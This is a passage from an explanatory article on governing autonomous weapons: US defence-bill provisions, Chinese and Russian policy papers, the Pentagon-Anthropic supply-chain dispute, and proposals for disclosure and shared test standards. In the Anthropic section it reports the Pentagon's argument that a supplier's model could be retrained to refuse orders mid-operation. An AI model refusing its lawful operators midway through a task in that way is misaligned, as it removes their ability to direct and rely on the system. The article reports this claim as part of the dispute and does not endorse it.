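Some critics doubt that the oversight would be effective. In Small Wars Journal (2026), Tsotniashvili called the provision a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable it might preserve only "the appearance of human control". The ethicist Jovana Davidovic pointed out that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens, which is a good reason to keep records of development as well as of attacks. The rules would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing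 office to check weapons against "adaptive adversaries", but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

None of this appears to have become law, judging by the latest public information. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That version also calls for updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the committee's text, which was still the only Senate version available. In November the Senate Appropriations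 Committee was still citing the measure by its Senate bill number. The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and the rules could be changed or dropped before then.

A more modest provision, section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, is already in force. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, it gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. This could discourage careless approvals, but it doesn't give the public or other governments the same access.

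### What China and Russia have published

China said in a 2021 paper on military AI that humans should keep control of weapons and remain responsible for them, and that states, especially large ones, should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Russia described its defence ministry's approach in a 2023 paper for the CCW, which also listed broad principles, including human responsibility and compliance with the laws of war.

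Neither government is known to have published steps like those in Directive 3000.09, which names the responsible officials, sets conditions for approval and allows a waiver. Both may have strict internal procedures, and Chinese commanders have their own reasons to want control because the Communist Party insists on controlling its army. But a secret procedure can't reassure a rival. A Chinese planner can read the American rules, including the waiver, but an American planner who wants to know whether a Chinese drone went through realistic tests has almost nothing official to read.

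### When a supplier refuses

A company can also restrain a military by refusing to sell to it. The largest such dispute began in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

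Anthropic objected partly because it considered AI not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon argued that a company could retrain its model to refuse orders in the middle of an operation. As evidence, officials cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

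An army needs to know what its software will do, and because the bans were in the contract, commanders could plan around them. The Pentagon could also have bought another model. It was harder to say whether the Pentagon could also punish the company for refusing.

Two courts, applying different laws, have ruled differently on the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, under a broader law from 2018. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's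 replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

The second designation therefore keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The case is about buying software and punishing a supplier, so the ruling won't determine which weapons the Pentagon may build.

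Other companies took the business. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. The agreement permits all lawful uses, but OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That condition is limited, because the policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which could preserve those limits if the Pentagon loosens the directive. xAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard. Google reportedly signed a similar deal in the spring, with wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight but no right to veto the Pentagon's decisions.

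Google's history suggests that one company's refusal achieves little. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

Refusals by language model companies also have little effect on the drones in Ukraine, because a drone's detector doesn't need Claude or GPT. They matter more for software that helps staff choose targets or direct many machines at once, where only a few companies make the best models. Even there, a refusal will probably delay a military rather than stop it, unless all the leading companies refuse together. The Anthropic dispute did help prompt the Senate committee's first attempt to regulate these weapons, according to Bloomberg Law.

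### Disclosure, tests and technical experts

Researchers have proposed several steps that governments could take without a treaty, including publishing more about their military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want public reports on use, and CNAS suggests that states describe how they test military AI without revealing the results. The United States already explains in general terms how it conducts legal reviews of weapons, but keeps individual reviews secret. Such descriptions are easy and safe to publish, but a government can waive the process it describes. The number of weapons reviewed, rejected and waived each year would be more informative and would reveal little about how any of them works.

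Another proposal is for states to agree on test standards. A useful standard would have to specify the test conditions, including how common real targets are. Otherwise two armies could truthfully report good results and mean very different things by them.

CNAS raises the objection that helping a rival test its weapons also makes them better. American advice might halve the number of accidents that Chinese drones cause in peacetime but also help them hit more ships in a war. Whether that is a good trade depends on which danger seems greater. Standards that focus on restraint avoid part of the problem. They could cover, for example, whether a drone boat holds its fire when a fishing boat approaches or when it loses its communications link. A military can share those tests without explaining how its weapons find a camouflaged tank.

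Fujimoto and Benz, along with Simmons-Edler and colleagues, want AI researchers to help write the rules. Diplomats need their help with questions such as whether an update can add an autonomous mode, or how many trials would show that a weapon is safe. Scientists did similar work in nuclear arms control, working out how to measure a warhead without exposing its design. American law has moved only slightly in this direction. The 2026 defence act created an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, but its members are senior Pentagon officials. Outside experts would be more independent, though many of the people who know military AI best work for companies that sell it.

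### Whether voluntary measures legitimise the weapons

Many campaigners for a treaty distrust these measures. They argue that a promise to use autonomous weapons "responsibly" treats the weapons as normal, and that governments can then cite the promise when they refuse to negotiate a ban. Some evidence supports this. The Senate committee's draft combines safeguards with a policy of using as much autonomy as practicable, and the United States has offered a non-binding text in Geneva as an alternative to a protocol.

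But voluntary measures don't seem to have reduced support for a treaty. The number of states that want binding rules grew while states were also joining the declarations. France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Political Declaration and later joined the call for negotiations. The United States opposed a treaty before it had a declaration to offer instead, and would probably still oppose one if the declaration didn't exist.

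China and Russia never joined the Political Declaration, and by 2026 the United States would not endorse the summit text. These refusals weaken the case made by defenders of voluntary measures, who argue that rivals will accept nothing stronger. Their argument is more convincing for narrow agreements between two militaries that often encounter each other. The United States and China have signed several such agreements, as did the United States and the Soviet Union at the height of their rivalry.

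Narrow agreements also do less to legitimise the weapons they cover. The 1972 agreement didn't require either navy to approve of the other's warships, and a state could likewise sign rules on collisions between drone boats while still campaigning for a ban. A general promise of responsible use deserves more suspicion, particularly when the government making it also decides what "responsible" means.
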